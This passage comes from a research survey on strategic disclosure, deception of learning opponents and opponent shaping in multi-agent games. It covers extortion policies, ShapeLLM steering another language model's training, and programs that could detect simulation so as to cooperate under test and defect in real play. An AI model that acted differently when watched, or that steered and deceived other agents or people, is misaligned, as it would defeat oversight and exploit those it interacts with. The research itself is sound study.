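A disclosed policy, unlike a disclosed fact, can respond to what the other side discloses. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz applied this idea to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in a framework known as program equilibrium. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Each then earns 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

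This program defects against any rival whose code differs from its own, even if the only difference is an extra space that doesn't affect behavior. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a more tolerant program that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019. Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

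Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that continues until one of them cooperates unconditionally, and each program back up the chain then cooperates in response. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 steps long on average. A program that always defects would exploit the occasional unconditional cooperation but average only 5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating.

In program equilibrium, players let others read their policies because the policies reward good behaviour. Kalai and colleagues' work on conditional commitments generalises this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that an unconditional promise is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma.

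### Disclosure with conditions attached

Tennenholtz's players have no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton's players do, and each has a device that examines the other players' devices, then decides which action to take and whether to disclose the player's private information to each of the others. In their basic construction, a device discloses only to players that use the agreed device. If everyone uses it, all the players learn the relevant facts and carry out an agreed plan. If one player uses a different device, the others share information among themselves, tell the deviator nothing, and choose the actions that hurt it most.

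DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that an outcome is then a possible equilibrium if and only if each player, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punish it and keep their own information secret. In the war example, country 2 could admit inspectors only if country 1's device committed it to offering 0.8 and leaving the weak point alone. A strong country 2 would then get 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it gets from war, and country 1 would get 0.2 instead of 0.1.

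They also wrote a program, similar to Oesterheld's, that carries out this scheme by simulation. It is slightly exploitable because it sometimes cooperates unconditionally. A player can gain at most M[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1] by deviating, where M is the largest payoff in the game. With M = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.10. The design must also prevent programs from detecting how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

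### Verification, selection and going first

All of these arguments rely on proof, but of different kinds. For unravelling, the buyer must be able to check a fact. For the other two, a player must also be able to check that the code it has read is the code that will act, which DiGiovanni and Clifton name as an obstacle. An agent could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. Reading the code may also expose private information that the agent meant to disclose only under certain conditions.

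One suggestion is to keep the private data in a separate module, or to place copies of both agents in a secure "box". The copies would inspect each other and report only the agreed outputs, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. Such a box helps only if agents trust it appropriately. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) compared how much ten language models disclosed when only a message claimed that their environment was secure and when a technical check also confirmed it. Seven models disclosed more after the check, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure score. The other three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, which had the largest change of all ten.

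An agent that discloses only genuine items can still choose which ones to show. For example, an agent that cooperates at random half the time has only a 3% chance of cooperating in every round of a five-round game. But if it privately plays 100 such games, it has a 96% chance of cooperating throughout at least one, and it can publish that one. This is easy for software, which can replay a game any number of times.

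A sender does best if it can commit in advance to a rule for what it will show. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) treats the payoff from the best such rule as an upper limit and identifies when a sender with verifiable evidence can reach it without committing. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a sender that commits publicly to one test but can run more in private and show only the results it likes. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender could benefit from choosing which results to show, the sender cannot reach that limit in any equilibrium. The possibility of selection therefore hurts the sender too, because the receiver discounts what it sees. An agent that publishes its complete program avoids this problem for its policy, but not for any memory or data the program reads.

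Going first and disclosing a fact unconditionally is dangerous because the player cannot take the fact back. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that earlier devices by Peters and Szentes, which disclosed facts unconditionally, left players exploitable when they tried to punish someone. A conditional policy is safer to publish. If one player in the prisoner's dilemma reveals Tennenholtz's program before the other has written anything, the other does best by submitting a copy. If the first player had instead revealed a program that always cooperates, it would have earned 0.

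### When another agent's policy could be available

An agent can also reveal its policy safely in some games where it must hide a private fact. In Aumann and Maschler's first game, the agent could announce that it will toss a coin in every round and still earn 1/4, as long as it hides the state and the result of each toss. Revealing an equilibrium policy is likewise safe in any zero-sum game, because by definition an opponent can't exploit it. Most trained policies fall short of equilibrium, however, and in a zero-sum game their owners can only lose by letting an opponent read them. Rival traders and network intruders therefore have no reason to provide the access that LOLA needs.

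Access to other agents' code is most plausible when one organisation runs all the agents. It is also plausible when agents with different owners could both gain from cooperation and a third party runs the programs they submit. An exchange or a smart contract (a program that a blockchain executes automatically) could guarantee that each agent runs the code the other side has read. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation and transparency among the research directions for helping AI agents trust one another.

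Opponents already have partial access to agents built on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An opponent that knows which model an agent uses can run a copy and observe its behaviour in as many situations as it likes. The copy will not include the agent's instructions, memory or any further training by its owner, and these may contain the information the agent has reason to hide.

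DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency their scheme requires. Any commitments in a neural network may be implicit in its parameters, so another agent could read all of them and still not know what the network will do in an untested situation. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubted that separately trained agents would understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated in advance. If an agent keeps learning, the parameters it discloses describe its policy only until the next update.

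## Misleading an opponent that learns from past play

Even an agent with no secrets can gain by controlling what an opponent infers from its actions. If the opponent predicts the agent's next action from its earlier ones, the agent can behave one way until the opponent adjusts, then switch. This works only if the opponent learns from past play, unlike a bluff in a single hand of poker. A pool hustler, for example, loses a few low-stakes games on purpose and then plays well when the stakes are higher.

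### Learners that count past actions

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of deception in games where two players choose actions simultaneously in each of T rounds. The learners are count-based, meaning their next choice depends only on how often the other player has chosen each action, not on the order of those actions.

The main example is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the action that would have earned the most against all the other player's past actions:

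bₜ = the action b that maximises Σᵢ cᵢ u(aᵢ, b),

where cᵢ is the number of times the other player has chosen action aᵢ, and u is the learner's payoff. Players in fictitious play follow the same rule. ERM is optimal if the other player draws every action at random from one unchanging distribution, because the past is then a fair sample of the future. A deceiver makes sure that it isn't.

Ahmadi and colleagues measure the gain from deception against a baseline in which the agent follows a fixed mixed strategy (a set of probabilities for its actions) that its opponent knows. Randomising does not count as deception here, since an opponent that knows the probabilities has no false beliefs about them. The Stackelberg value, V, is the most that the agent can earn per round in this way against an opponent that best-responds. The deception bonus is the highest total that any sequence of T actions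 earns against the learner, minus T × V.

### A worked example

In one of their games, the learner wants to match the deceiver's action and the deceiver wants to avoid a match. The learner also has a safe action, c, which gives it a tiny payoff. The table lists the deceiver's payoff first and uses 0.001 for the tiny payoff.

| | Learner plays a | Learner plays b | Learner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
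| **Deceiver plays a** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0.001 |
| **Deceiver plays b** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0.001 |

The deceiver's best strategy to announce is a fair coin toss between a and b. The learner would then average 0 from a or b and 0.001 from c, so it would choose c and the deceiver would earn 0, which is the Stackelberg value. If the deceiver announced a noticeable preference for either action, the learner would match it and the deceiver would lose.

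Suppose the learner uses ERM and the deceiver plays b, a, b, a and so on. The learner breaks ties by choosing the leftmost column.

| Round | What a, b and c would have earned the learner so far | Learner plays | Deceiver plays | Deceiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | a | b | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, 0.001 | b | a | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.002 | c | b | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, 0.003 | b | a | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0.004 | c | b | 0 |

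The last two rows then repeat. Over 100 rounds, the deceiver earns 1 in the first round and 1 in each of the 50 even-numbered rounds, for a total of 51. No other sequence earns more, because after the first round the deceiver wins only when it plays the action it has used less often, and it needs an earlier round to create each such imbalance.

The learner correctly counts that the deceiver plays each action half the time, but it wrongly assumes that the order is random. A learner that only counts actions would lose just as much if the deceiver announced that it would alternate. The bonus therefore measures what an agent can gain from a learner's wrong assumption, whether or not the agent conceals anything.

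### How large the bonus can be

Ahmadi and colleagues show that the bonus can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game. They give the deceiver a third action, also called c, which wins B from the learner if both play c and otherwise earns nothing. The deceiver plays b and then a, which makes the learner switch to its safe action, c, and then plays c itself. With B = 1,000, the deceiver earns 1,000 in that round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 1,099. An announced strategy earns almost nothing, because the learner would avoid c unless the announced probability of c were tiny.

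In other games the deceiver gets no bonus. If one of the learner's actions is best whatever the deceiver does, an ERM learner will choose that action after any history of play.

Finding the best deception can take a lot of planning. In one game where the deceiver has five actions, only one pair of actions gives it any reward, and it needs at least 12,901 rounds to lure the learner into playing the learner's action in that pair. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to compute a sequence of actions that achieves even a fixed fraction of the highest possible total reward against ERM. This also holds in zero-sum games.

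The proof gives a learner only weak protection, because it concerns the hardest games and small ones are easy to solve. A deceiver can work out the best total payoff for every combination of action counts. With two actions and 100 rounds, this takes a table of about 10,000 entries, though with ten actions it would take about 10²⁰. A deceiver can also gain from a sequence that isn't the best one.

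The deceiver also doesn't always need to know the learner's rule. If it knows only that the learner uses one of several count-based rules and remembers the last m rounds, it can prepare a good sequence of actions for each rule, try them all, and increasingly use those that earn more reward. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that this strategy earns at least half the best possible total reward, minus a shortfall that grows like √T, where T is the number of rounds. Their proof assumes that the deceiver has a "blank" action that can reset the learner's memory.

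To estimate how much deception typically gains, Ahmadi and colleagues computed the bonus against ERM in random games with payoffs between −1 and 1, using 500 games for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games, where it rose with the number of actions. It stayed low in general-sum games, where the players' interests can partly coincide. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. They conclude that deception tends to help in competitive settings and adds little where the players can benefit each other.

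Part of this contrast probably comes from the choice of benchmark and learner. In a zero-sum game, an announced strategy earns no more than the equilibrium value, so everything the deceiver gains by predicting the learner counts as a gain over that benchmark. ERM is also completely predictable, because it never randomises. The experiments are good evidence that ERM is a poor rule against a rival that knows it, but they do not show how well deception works against less predictable learners.

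### Steering learners that have low regret

Any learner that never randomises is vulnerable to an opponent that can foresee its choice, because the opponent can give that choice a payoff of 0 and every alternative a payoff of 1. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses this argument to show that every deterministic rule has a worst-case regret of at least 1/2 per round.

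A standard remedy is exponential weights, which chooses actions at random but favours those that would have earned more so far. With k actions and payoffs that span a range h, its expected regret over n rounds is at most 2h√(n ln k). In the worked example, this limits the deceiver's expected total over 10,000 rounds to about 420, compared with 5,001 against ERM. Over 100 rounds the limit is 42, not much lower than the 51 it could earn against ERM.

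Low regret is enough protection in that game because the players' interests are almost directly opposed. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a game where low regret is not enough. The deceiver's payoff again comes first, and 0.1 stands in for a small positive number.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
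| **Deceiver plays top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Deceiver plays bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The deceiver wants to play bottom while the learner plays right. If it announces that it will play bottom with probability above one half, the learner chooses middle and the deceiver loses 2. If the announced probability is one half or less, the deceiver averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is 0.

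Over 1,000 rounds, the deceiver can instead play top 500 times and then bottom 500 times. Suppose for simplicity that the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far.

| Rounds completed | Total for left | Total for middle | Total for right | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Keeps playing left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Switches to right |
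| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (The game ends) |

The deceiver earns nothing for the first 550 rounds and then 2 per round, for a total of about 900. Middle is the learner's best action from round 501 on, but its bad record from the first half hides this until the end.

The learner finishes with a total of 0. Playing middle or right throughout would also have earned 0, and playing left would have lost 450, so the learner has no regret, and an ordinary regret guarantee cannot reveal what went wrong.

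Deng and colleagues proved that this works against every "mean-based" learner, meaning one that rarely chooses an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Exponential weights and several other popular rules are mean-based, and the same sequence of actions works against all of them. The deceiver needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its parameters or exact rule, which is much less than LOLA requires. Hartline describes a similar result for sales, in which a seller can extract the entire surplus of a buyer who bids using a mean-based rule, which is more than the best fixed price would earn.

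A learner with low regret does hold a deceiver to roughly the Stackelberg value in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, and in games where the learner has only two actions. But no learner with low regret can push a deceiver much below this value, because the deceiver can play its best announced strategy in every round and wait for the learner to best-respond. For example, a car that never gives way at a merge will teach a learning car to give way every time. This strategy earns the deceiver at least as much as any equilibrium of the single-round game, and often more.

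In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) asked how hard it is to compute nearly optimal steering when the deceiver knows the learner's rule. It is easy in zero-sum games, because a deceiver that best-responds to the learner's current probabilities in each round earns at least the equilibrium value, and no sequence can beat that value by more than the learner's regret. Ahmadi and colleagues' hardness result for zero-sum games does not contradict this, because ERM's regret is not low. In general-sum games, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best sequence against a mean-based learner. A deceiver can still gain without such an algorithm, as the one in the last example did when it earned 900.

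### Imitating a different opponent

A learner may also use past play to infer what its opponent wants. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds to it. A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try several commitments and learn from the responses. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, point out that this relies on the follower responding truthfully. They show that a follower can benefit significantly by behaving as if it had different payoffs, and that this can leave the leader with a highly suboptimal strategy.

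Suppose a seller posts a price each day and a buyer values the product at 10. If the buyer accepts every price up to 10, the seller will learn to charge 10 and the buyer will gain nothing. If the buyer refuses every price above 6, the seller will settle on 6 and the buyer will gain 4 per day. Refusing prices of 9, 8 and 7 as the seller lowers its price costs the buyer 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, which it recovers within two days at a price of 6.

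The buyer's record is identical to that of someone who really values the product at 6, so a better model of the buyer would not help. Low regret would not help either, because 6 is the best price against a buyer that refuses to pay more.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) examines how a follower can deceive a leader that learns by observing either the follower's best responses or its payoffs. The paper treats the follower's choice of a false identity as an optimisation problem and includes an example in which the deception leaves the follower better off.

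The leader can defend itself by deciding in advance how much the follower's behaviour will influence it. Suppose 70% of buyers value the product at 10 and the rest at 6. If buyers were truthful, a seller that tailored its price to each buyer would average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Once every buyer imitates the lower type, that seller gets 6. A seller that ignores behaviour and always charges 10 averages 0.7 × 10 = 7. Gan and colleagues found that well-designed policies reduce the leader's loss, but that computing the best policy is intractable. Without deception, the leader can compute its best strategy efficiently.

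### Deceptive routes and an observer that learns

Deception by movement is a long-standing problem in robotics and planning. For example, a driver carrying cash may want to choose a route that does not reveal the destination to anyone watching. Most research on this problem assumes an observer that never learns. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, let the observer learn over 400 episodes. Each episode had three steps:

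1. The agent travelled across a grid to its real destination, which was one of five candidates.
2. The observer saw the first 40–60% of the route and assigned a probability to each candidate.
3. The observer then learned the full route and the real destination and retrained its neural network, while the agent learned what probabilities the observer had assigned.

An agent designed for single encounters took a deliberately ambiguous route. It did well at first because the observer had trained only on honest routes, but it kept taking much the same route, and the observer soon learned where that route led. A second agent adjusted its policy after every episode, but it also became easier to predict, because each adjustment was based on the observer as it had been before it retrained.

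Cao and colleagues' own method, DeMP, adds a slower update. After every two episodes, it changes the parameters from which the agent's adjustments start, so that the adjusted policy deceives the observer better. It computes this change by differentiating through the agent's recent updates. In 100 repetitions of the experiment, the observer consistently gave the real destination a lower probability against DeMP than against any other method. DeMP's routes kept changing and were slightly longer than the others.

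DeMP slowed the observer's progress without stopping it. In a second test, "pirates" chased the agent by heading for the destination the observer rated most likely. They caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but catches rose most slowly for DeMP.

DeMP also received the observer's exact probabilities after every episode, which a real driver would not have. The observer treated each route as an ordinary training example and did not account for possible deception by the agent.

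### Learning rules that resist steering

In the game with top and bottom, the learner played right for about 450 rounds in which middle would have earned 1 more per round. Ordinary regret doesn't measure this loss because it compares the learner's play only with playing the same action in every round. Swap regret also compares it with rules such as "whenever you played right, play middle instead". The learner's ordinary regret in that game was 0, but its swap regret was about 450.

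Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, a deceiver's average payoff cannot stay above the Stackelberg value. The argument has four steps:

1. Sort the rounds into groups according to which action the learner played.
2. In each group, treat the frequencies of the deceiver's actions as a mixed strategy.
3. The learner's action must be almost a best response to that strategy, since otherwise swapping it for another action would have gained a significant amount.
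4. The deceiver therefore earned about what it would have earned by announcing that strategy, which is at most V. This is true of every group, so it is also true of the overall average.

This also explains why low regret is enough when the learner has two actions. The only swaps are always playing the first, always playing the second, and exchanging the two, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains.

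A method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour achieves low swap regret by keeping a separate set of weights for each of the learner's actions. Each set determines what to play in place of its action. A learner with ten actions needs 100 weights instead of 10, so the extra computation is small. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025), low swap regret is also necessary to avoid being steered in games with a simple payoff table.

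Hartline notes that ERM is optimal when the environment draws payoffs from one fixed distribution, so a learner that guards against deception may learn more slowly when the opponent is honest. The protection can also take a long time to have any effect. Hartline illustrates this with a game in which a deceiver earns 1 if it plays up and the learner plays left, and 0 otherwise. When the deceiver plays up, the learner earns 0.01 by playing right and 0 by playing left. The Stackelberg value is 0, but if the learner's average swap regret is r, the deceiver may earn as much as r/0.01 per round. If r falls like 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, this bound drops to 0.1 per round only after a million rounds.

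These guarantees limit what a deceiver gains, which in general-sum games can be very different from what the learner loses. In this game, the learner loses at most 0.01 per round, however much the deceiver gains. In the game with top and bottom, the learner earned 0 when deceived and would have earned the same against the best announced strategy.

### When the game is more complicated

Low swap regret is not enough when players have private information or move several times in sequence, as in auctions, poker and bargaining. For two-player games of this kind, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues define a stronger measure called profile swap regret. It divides the record of play into pairs of strategies, one for the learner and one for the opponent, and adds up what the learner could have gained by best-responding in each pair. A record can be divided in many ways, and the measure uses the division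 with the smallest total.

A learner resists steering in these games exactly when its profile swap regret per round shrinks to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give efficient algorithms that achieve this and limit a deceiver's total gain above the Stackelberg value to the order of √(dT), where d is the dimension of the game and T is the number of rounds. With d = 100 and a million rounds, that is about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants. The algorithms keep profile swap regret low even though computing it from a finished record of play is NP-hard.

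Like Liu, Wang and Jin's algorithm for revealed policies, these algorithms need access to the opponent's full strategy in every round. In poker, this would include how the opponent would have played hands it did not hold.

A deceiver can steer several learners together even if each has low swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 for matching the deceiver's choice of 0 or 1, while the deceiver earns 1 whenever the learners' choices differ. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method. If the deceiver alternates between 0 and 1, neither option ever gets ahead by more than one round, so both learners keep choosing almost at random and differ about half the time. If the deceiver instead tosses a coin, chance runs of 0s or 1s lead both learners to favor the same option,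 so they differ less often. Alternating therefore earns the deceiver more than any fixed mixed strategy. The proven advantage is only about 0.00001 per round, but it does not disappear as the game goes on.

They also designed algorithms that protect a group of learners jointly. These algorithms require the learners to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is believed to be intractable in large games. Collina and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable in general, because any efficient method of joint protection could also be used to find approximate equilibria efficiently.

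The motivating example is a group of sellers who want to protect themselves from the owner of an online marketplace. The sellers do not need to know the owner's payoffs, but they must know each other's, and the joint protection holds only if all of them follow the agreed algorithm. If one seller abandons it, a modified version still gives each of the others low swap regret, but it no longer guarantees that the owner cannot steer them as a group.

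## Influencing other learners without access to their policies

An agent that plans a deception in advance needs some information about the learner it faces, such as its payoffs or the kind of rule it follows, and LOLA also needs the learner's parameters. In newer shaping methods, agents learn by trial and error how their behaviour changes an opponent. They train against opponents that keep learning, and most can then influence new opponents without seeing their parameters, payoffs or learning rules.

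### Making the opponent's learning part of the environment

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, introduced a method called M-FOS. It uses a "meta-game" in which each step is a whole episode of the original game:

- The state is the pair of policies that the two agents used in the last episode.
- The action is the agent's choice of policy for the next episode.
- The reward is the agent's return from that episode.
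- Between steps, the opponent updates its policy by whatever rule it follows.

In the meta-game, the opponent's update is part of how the environment changes, so the agent can learn its effects from experience without knowing the update rule. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it without differentiating through the opponent's update. LOLA looks one update ahead, whereas M-FOS maximised its total reward over 100 updates.

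Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the LOLA experiments, where mutual cooperation earns each agent −1 and mutual defection −2. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round and the learner −2.14. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between outright defection and a policy resembling extortion. This worked because a naive learner moves towards its best response in small steps, and M-FOS changed its policy before the learner got there.

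Extortion is a type of policy for the prisoner's dilemma that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. It ties the two players' rewards together so that the opponent gains by cooperating but the extorting agent gains more. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, one such policy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the agent cooperated, 7/26 after only the opponent cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. Long-run rewards per round are then:

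| How often the opponent cooperates | Extorting agent earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Under extortion, the agent's gain over mutual defection is always three times the opponent's. An opponent that treats this policy as fixed does best by always cooperating, even though it gains less than the agent. M-FOS learned a close approximation of extortion when it trained against an opponent that could see its next policy and play a best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71.

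M-FOS also exploited LOLA, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but this result depended on the training method. Lu and colleagues tried both a genetic algorithm and PPO and reported the better result for each match-up. With PPO, M-FOS and LOLA scored almost the same, at −1.03 and −1.02.

To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, Lu and colleagues first trained each against naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with the other M-FOS agent. The agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, with an average reward of −1.01.

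M-FOS does not need the opponent's learning rule, but in these small games it read the opponent's policy after every episode. In the Coin Game, where a policy is a large neural network, it used a record of the last episode instead. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes this second version as suitable when past trajectories represent the policies well enough. M-FOS still worked against a PPO learner in the Coin Game, scoring 44 to the learner's −25, while two M-FOS agents playing each other scored about 21 each.

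### Acting on the agent's own history

M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to adjust the first between episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi et al., 2023) introduced SHAPER, which replaces both with a single network. The network's memory lasts through a series of episodes against the same opponent, which updates its policy after each episode. The memory therefore covers both what the opponent did earlier in the current episode, which the agent needs to reward or punish it, and how the opponent's behaviour has changed between episodes, which shows how it learns. SHAPER's own parameters change only after the series ends.

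In a finite version of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, SHAPER averaged −0.1 against naive learners, which averaged −2.8. M-FOS averaged −0.6 and its opponents −2.3. To test the value of the longer memory, Khan and colleagues had the opponent stop learning after two episodes. SHAPER detected the change and switched to exploiting the opponent's now fixed policy. It averaged −0.8, while a version without memory of earlier episodes averaged −1.25. In matching pennies, remembering earlier episodes was essential when each episode lasted two rounds but made no difference when each lasted 100, since a long episode can reveal enough about the opponent's current policy by itself.

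They also found that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping. A method with no memory did about as well as SHAPER, because the positions of the agents and coins often reveal what the opponent has just done. A trained agent could also pick up every coin before a newly started opponent reached any. The opponent then learned nothing, but the scores looked the same as if shaping had succeeded.

SHAPER's influence sometimes benefited both agents. In one larger grid game, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix each one holds sets its probability of cooperating when they meet. SHAPER took most of the defect coins in the early episodes, which left its opponent mainly with cooperate coins, and the opponent learned to prefer them. SHAPER scored 22.4 points per episode and its opponent 21.5, while two naive learners scored 5.6 each.

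### Giving an action credit for what it teaches

Learners usually update from a batch of games played in parallel, which makes it harder to measure how a shaping agent's actions affect them. Suppose an opponent learns from 16 games at once. In one game, the agent gives up 1 point to reward cooperation, and the opponent's next update raises the agent's later reward by 0.2 points in every game. The sacrifice gains 3.2 points in total, but an algorithm that evaluates each game separately counts only 0.2 of them and so trains the agent not to make the sacrifice.

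Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived a rule called COALA-PG that counts them all. With B parallel games, it weights an action in game b by

(1/B) × [rewards in game b until the episode ends + rewards in all B games in later episodes].

Like SHAPER, COALA-PG trains a network with a long memory that acts only on its own history, so it does not need the opponents' policies or learning rules. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents trained this way extorted naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma. The COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other only if their training group also contained naive learners. In groups of only COALA-PG agents, they all defected.

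Meulemans and colleagues explain this with two opposing pressures. Playing naive learners teaches an agent that its behaviour can make others cooperate, which pulls it from permanent defection towards extortion. Playing another extorting agent then pushes it towards cooperation. In the worked example above, two extorting agents eventually defect forever, because neither cooperates after mutual defection. Each could raise its reward from 1 to 1.91 by always cooperating, so each has a reason to become more cooperative. Without naive learners, the agents never see how others respond to being rewarded or punished, and they never leave mutual defection.

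### Cooperation between agents that do not know whom they face

COALA-PG still separates agents that update often from agents that watch them do so. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this separation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a follow-up by an overlapping team. They trained two agents with ordinary reinforcement learning on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against the other and half against opponents with fixed strategies, without being told whom it was facing. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

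The agents learned to cooperate with each other. They fell into mutual defection when Weis and colleagues made either of two changes:

- telling each agent whom it faced, by giving it a fixed opponent's five probabilities or a signal that it was playing the other learning agent;
- removing the fixed opponents, so that the agents trained only against each other.

In this case, privileged information made the outcome worse for both agents. Weis and colleagues traced the reason by training the agents in stages:

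1. An agent that trains only against the random strategies learns to work out during each game which one it faces, and to move towards the best response. Its parameters stay the same during the game, but its memory makes it behave like a learner.
2. This makes it vulnerable to extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze the agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it into cooperating on unfair terms.
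3. Two extorting agents that train against each other become more cooperative, both within games and from one parameter update to the next.

An agent that knows its opponent from the start doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the other agent has no adaptation to shape. It can probably also use one policy for the varied pool of fixed opponents and another for the other learner, so what it learns from the pool has less effect on how it plays the other learner.

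This is a simpler route to cooperation than M-FOS or COALA-PG, and the stages and ablations support the explanation well. But Weis and colleagues tested it in only one game, with small networks. Both learning algorithms they used produced cooperation in the mixed pool. In the separate test of stage 3, however, agents that used A2C, the more standard algorithm, sometimes went back to defecting after they had begun to cooperate.

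### Shaping with language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted SHAPER's approach to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, puts the memory that shaping requires into the prompt, which contains the last round's actions and a count of how often each outcome has occurred. The opponent was retrained after every 20 rounds and the shaper after every 100. Both were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from 2024, and each chose its action by writing a single token.

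| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player that hunts a hare gets a smaller reward whatever the other does. Ordinary learners settled on hunting hares in 90% of runs, while a shaper always led its opponent to hunt the stag.

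Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode, to check whether extra information alone could explain the shaper's success, and found that it could not. But they did not test trained shapers on new opponents. Each shaper played its final games against the opponent it had trained with, and when they varied the opponent's initial behaviour, they trained a new shaper each time. The results therefore show that one language model can steer another's training over many updates, but not that it could do the same to a model it had not trained with.

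### DUOS: learning the update rule itself

In SHAPER and COALA-PG, everything the agent has learned about influencing others is inside the network that plays the game. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) separates that knowledge from the playing network. Its method, DUOS, trains one network to be an update rule, which then trains a second network to play. The second network starts each "lifetime" of matches with a random policy, so any skill it acquires comes from the rule.

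In two-action games, the policy again consists of five probabilities, for the first round and each previous outcome. After every 20-round match, the rule receives the following for each of these five situations:

- how often the situation occurred;
- how often the opponent chose each action in it;
- the agent's current probability of each action;
- the agent's average reward in it.

It also receives the agent's own payoff table and has a memory of earlier matches. For each situation it outputs a number between −1 and 1, which it adds to the log-odds of the first action, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that action. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, so one match can raise p from 50% to at most 73%.

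Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise the agent's average reward over lifetimes of up to 100 matches. At first, copies of DUOS and naive learners each had 40% of the weight in training, and opponents that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected had 10% each. The program added random noise to the rule's outputs and ran four lifetimes from each starting point. It then reinforced the changes from lifetimes that earned more reward than the average of the other three. This method did not require differentiating through the opponent's learning.

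The clearest evidence of shaping comes from the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. DUOS and a naive learner both cooperated in about half the rounds at first. By the 50th match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%, which earned DUOS 4.39 per round. Over the whole lifetime, the naive learner averaged 0.90 per round, less than the 1 it would have earned from permanent mutual defection.

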